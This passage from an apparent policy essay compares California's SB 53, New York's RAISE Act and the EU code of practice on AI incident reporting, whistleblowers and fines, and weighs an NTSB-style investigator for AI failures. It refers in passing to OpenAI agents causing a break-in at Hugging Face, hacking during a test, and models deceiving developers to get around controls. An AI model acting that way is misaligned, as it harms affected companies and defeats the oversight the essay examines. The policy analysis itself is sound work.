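| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious risks, and requires an anonymous channel | No section of its own | An EU directive protects people who report breaches |
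| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. A lab can break the law by ignoring its own rules, whereas Uber's phone policy had no such legal force. But labs write most of those rules themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the states' most ambitious AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and its maximum fines fell to a tenth of the original amounts.

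The labs have responded by separating their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules, and it says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. This separation may let a lab weaken its more ambitious commitments without breaking any law. xAI dated its renamed framework 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, so the law seems to have affected at least its published documents.

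SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this clause applies. The EU's code is clearer and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Under a narrow definition, as with NHTSA's crash reports, regulators don't hear about the near misses they could learn most from.

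The whistleblower section of SB 53 has a similar limit. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks, but not contractors like Cruise's remote operators.

The fines in the two state laws are small for companies of this size. OpenAI earns $1 million in less than eight minutes (author's arithmetic). California's suit over the break-in seeks penalties at the rate set by the state's general law on unfair business practices, which suggests that the state is not relying mainly on SB 53. Even so, SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among its regulatory risks when it filed to sell shares, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

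The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring Schuett's model. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for serious risks among the people who own them, those who support and monitor that work, and those who give the board independent assurance, backed by an internal audit function or an equivalent. Signatories also agree not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but can show that it does in another way.

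A federal law could override the state rules, which stand until Congress passes one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. According to CSIS, the government's stated goal is a single framework that overrides state laws. A bipartisan federal bill, the Great American AI Act, was drafted in June 2026, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

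### Could an NTSB for AI work?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since the 2010s for a national algorithms safety board modelled on the NTSB. No agency investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The public learned how OpenAI's agents behaved because OpenAI invited METR in. It may learn who ignored the warnings only if California's lawsuit makes the records public.

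A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an investigation. The state wants to prove a violation and the company wants to avoid liability, so employees have good reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB's reports can't be used in civil suits for damages, which makes it less risky to speak candidly to its investigators.

The NTSB can also demand evidence by entering premises, inspecting records and issuing subpoenas, whereas METR could examine only the dates that OpenAI chose. An investigator of AI incidents would need the NTSB's powers even more than a crash investigator does. After a crash, there is a damaged car and a road to examine, and often witnesses to interview, but nearly all the evidence of an AI agent's behaviour may be on the lab's own computers.

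In 2022 the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was modeled on the NTSB but had no power to compel evidence. In 2024 it reported on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service and found the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the breach and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board.

So an investigator without subpoena power can find out a lot when the company chooses to cooperate. Microsoft sells to the government and could hardly refuse. An AI lab with less to lose might refuse. A board that depends on a lab's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it, a pressure that METR admitted feeling. The cyber board's members also had no job security, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025 while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

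Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each lab would solve part of the access problem. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the principles Amodei wants in law. Evaluators already in the building could notice a warning before anyone outside knew there was something to investigate. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the lab can end it. Evaluators who work alongside a lab's staff for months may also become reluctant to blame them.

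An investigator would also have to choose which incidents to study. California counts more than 80 at OpenAI alone, and METR's team needed six days on site to study one of them. A law could require labs to report all such incidents briefly and preserve the logs and staff messages, so that investigators could examine a few in depth. Labs might otherwise delete the evidence before an investigator asked for it, since deleting routine logs is easy and often sensible for privacy.
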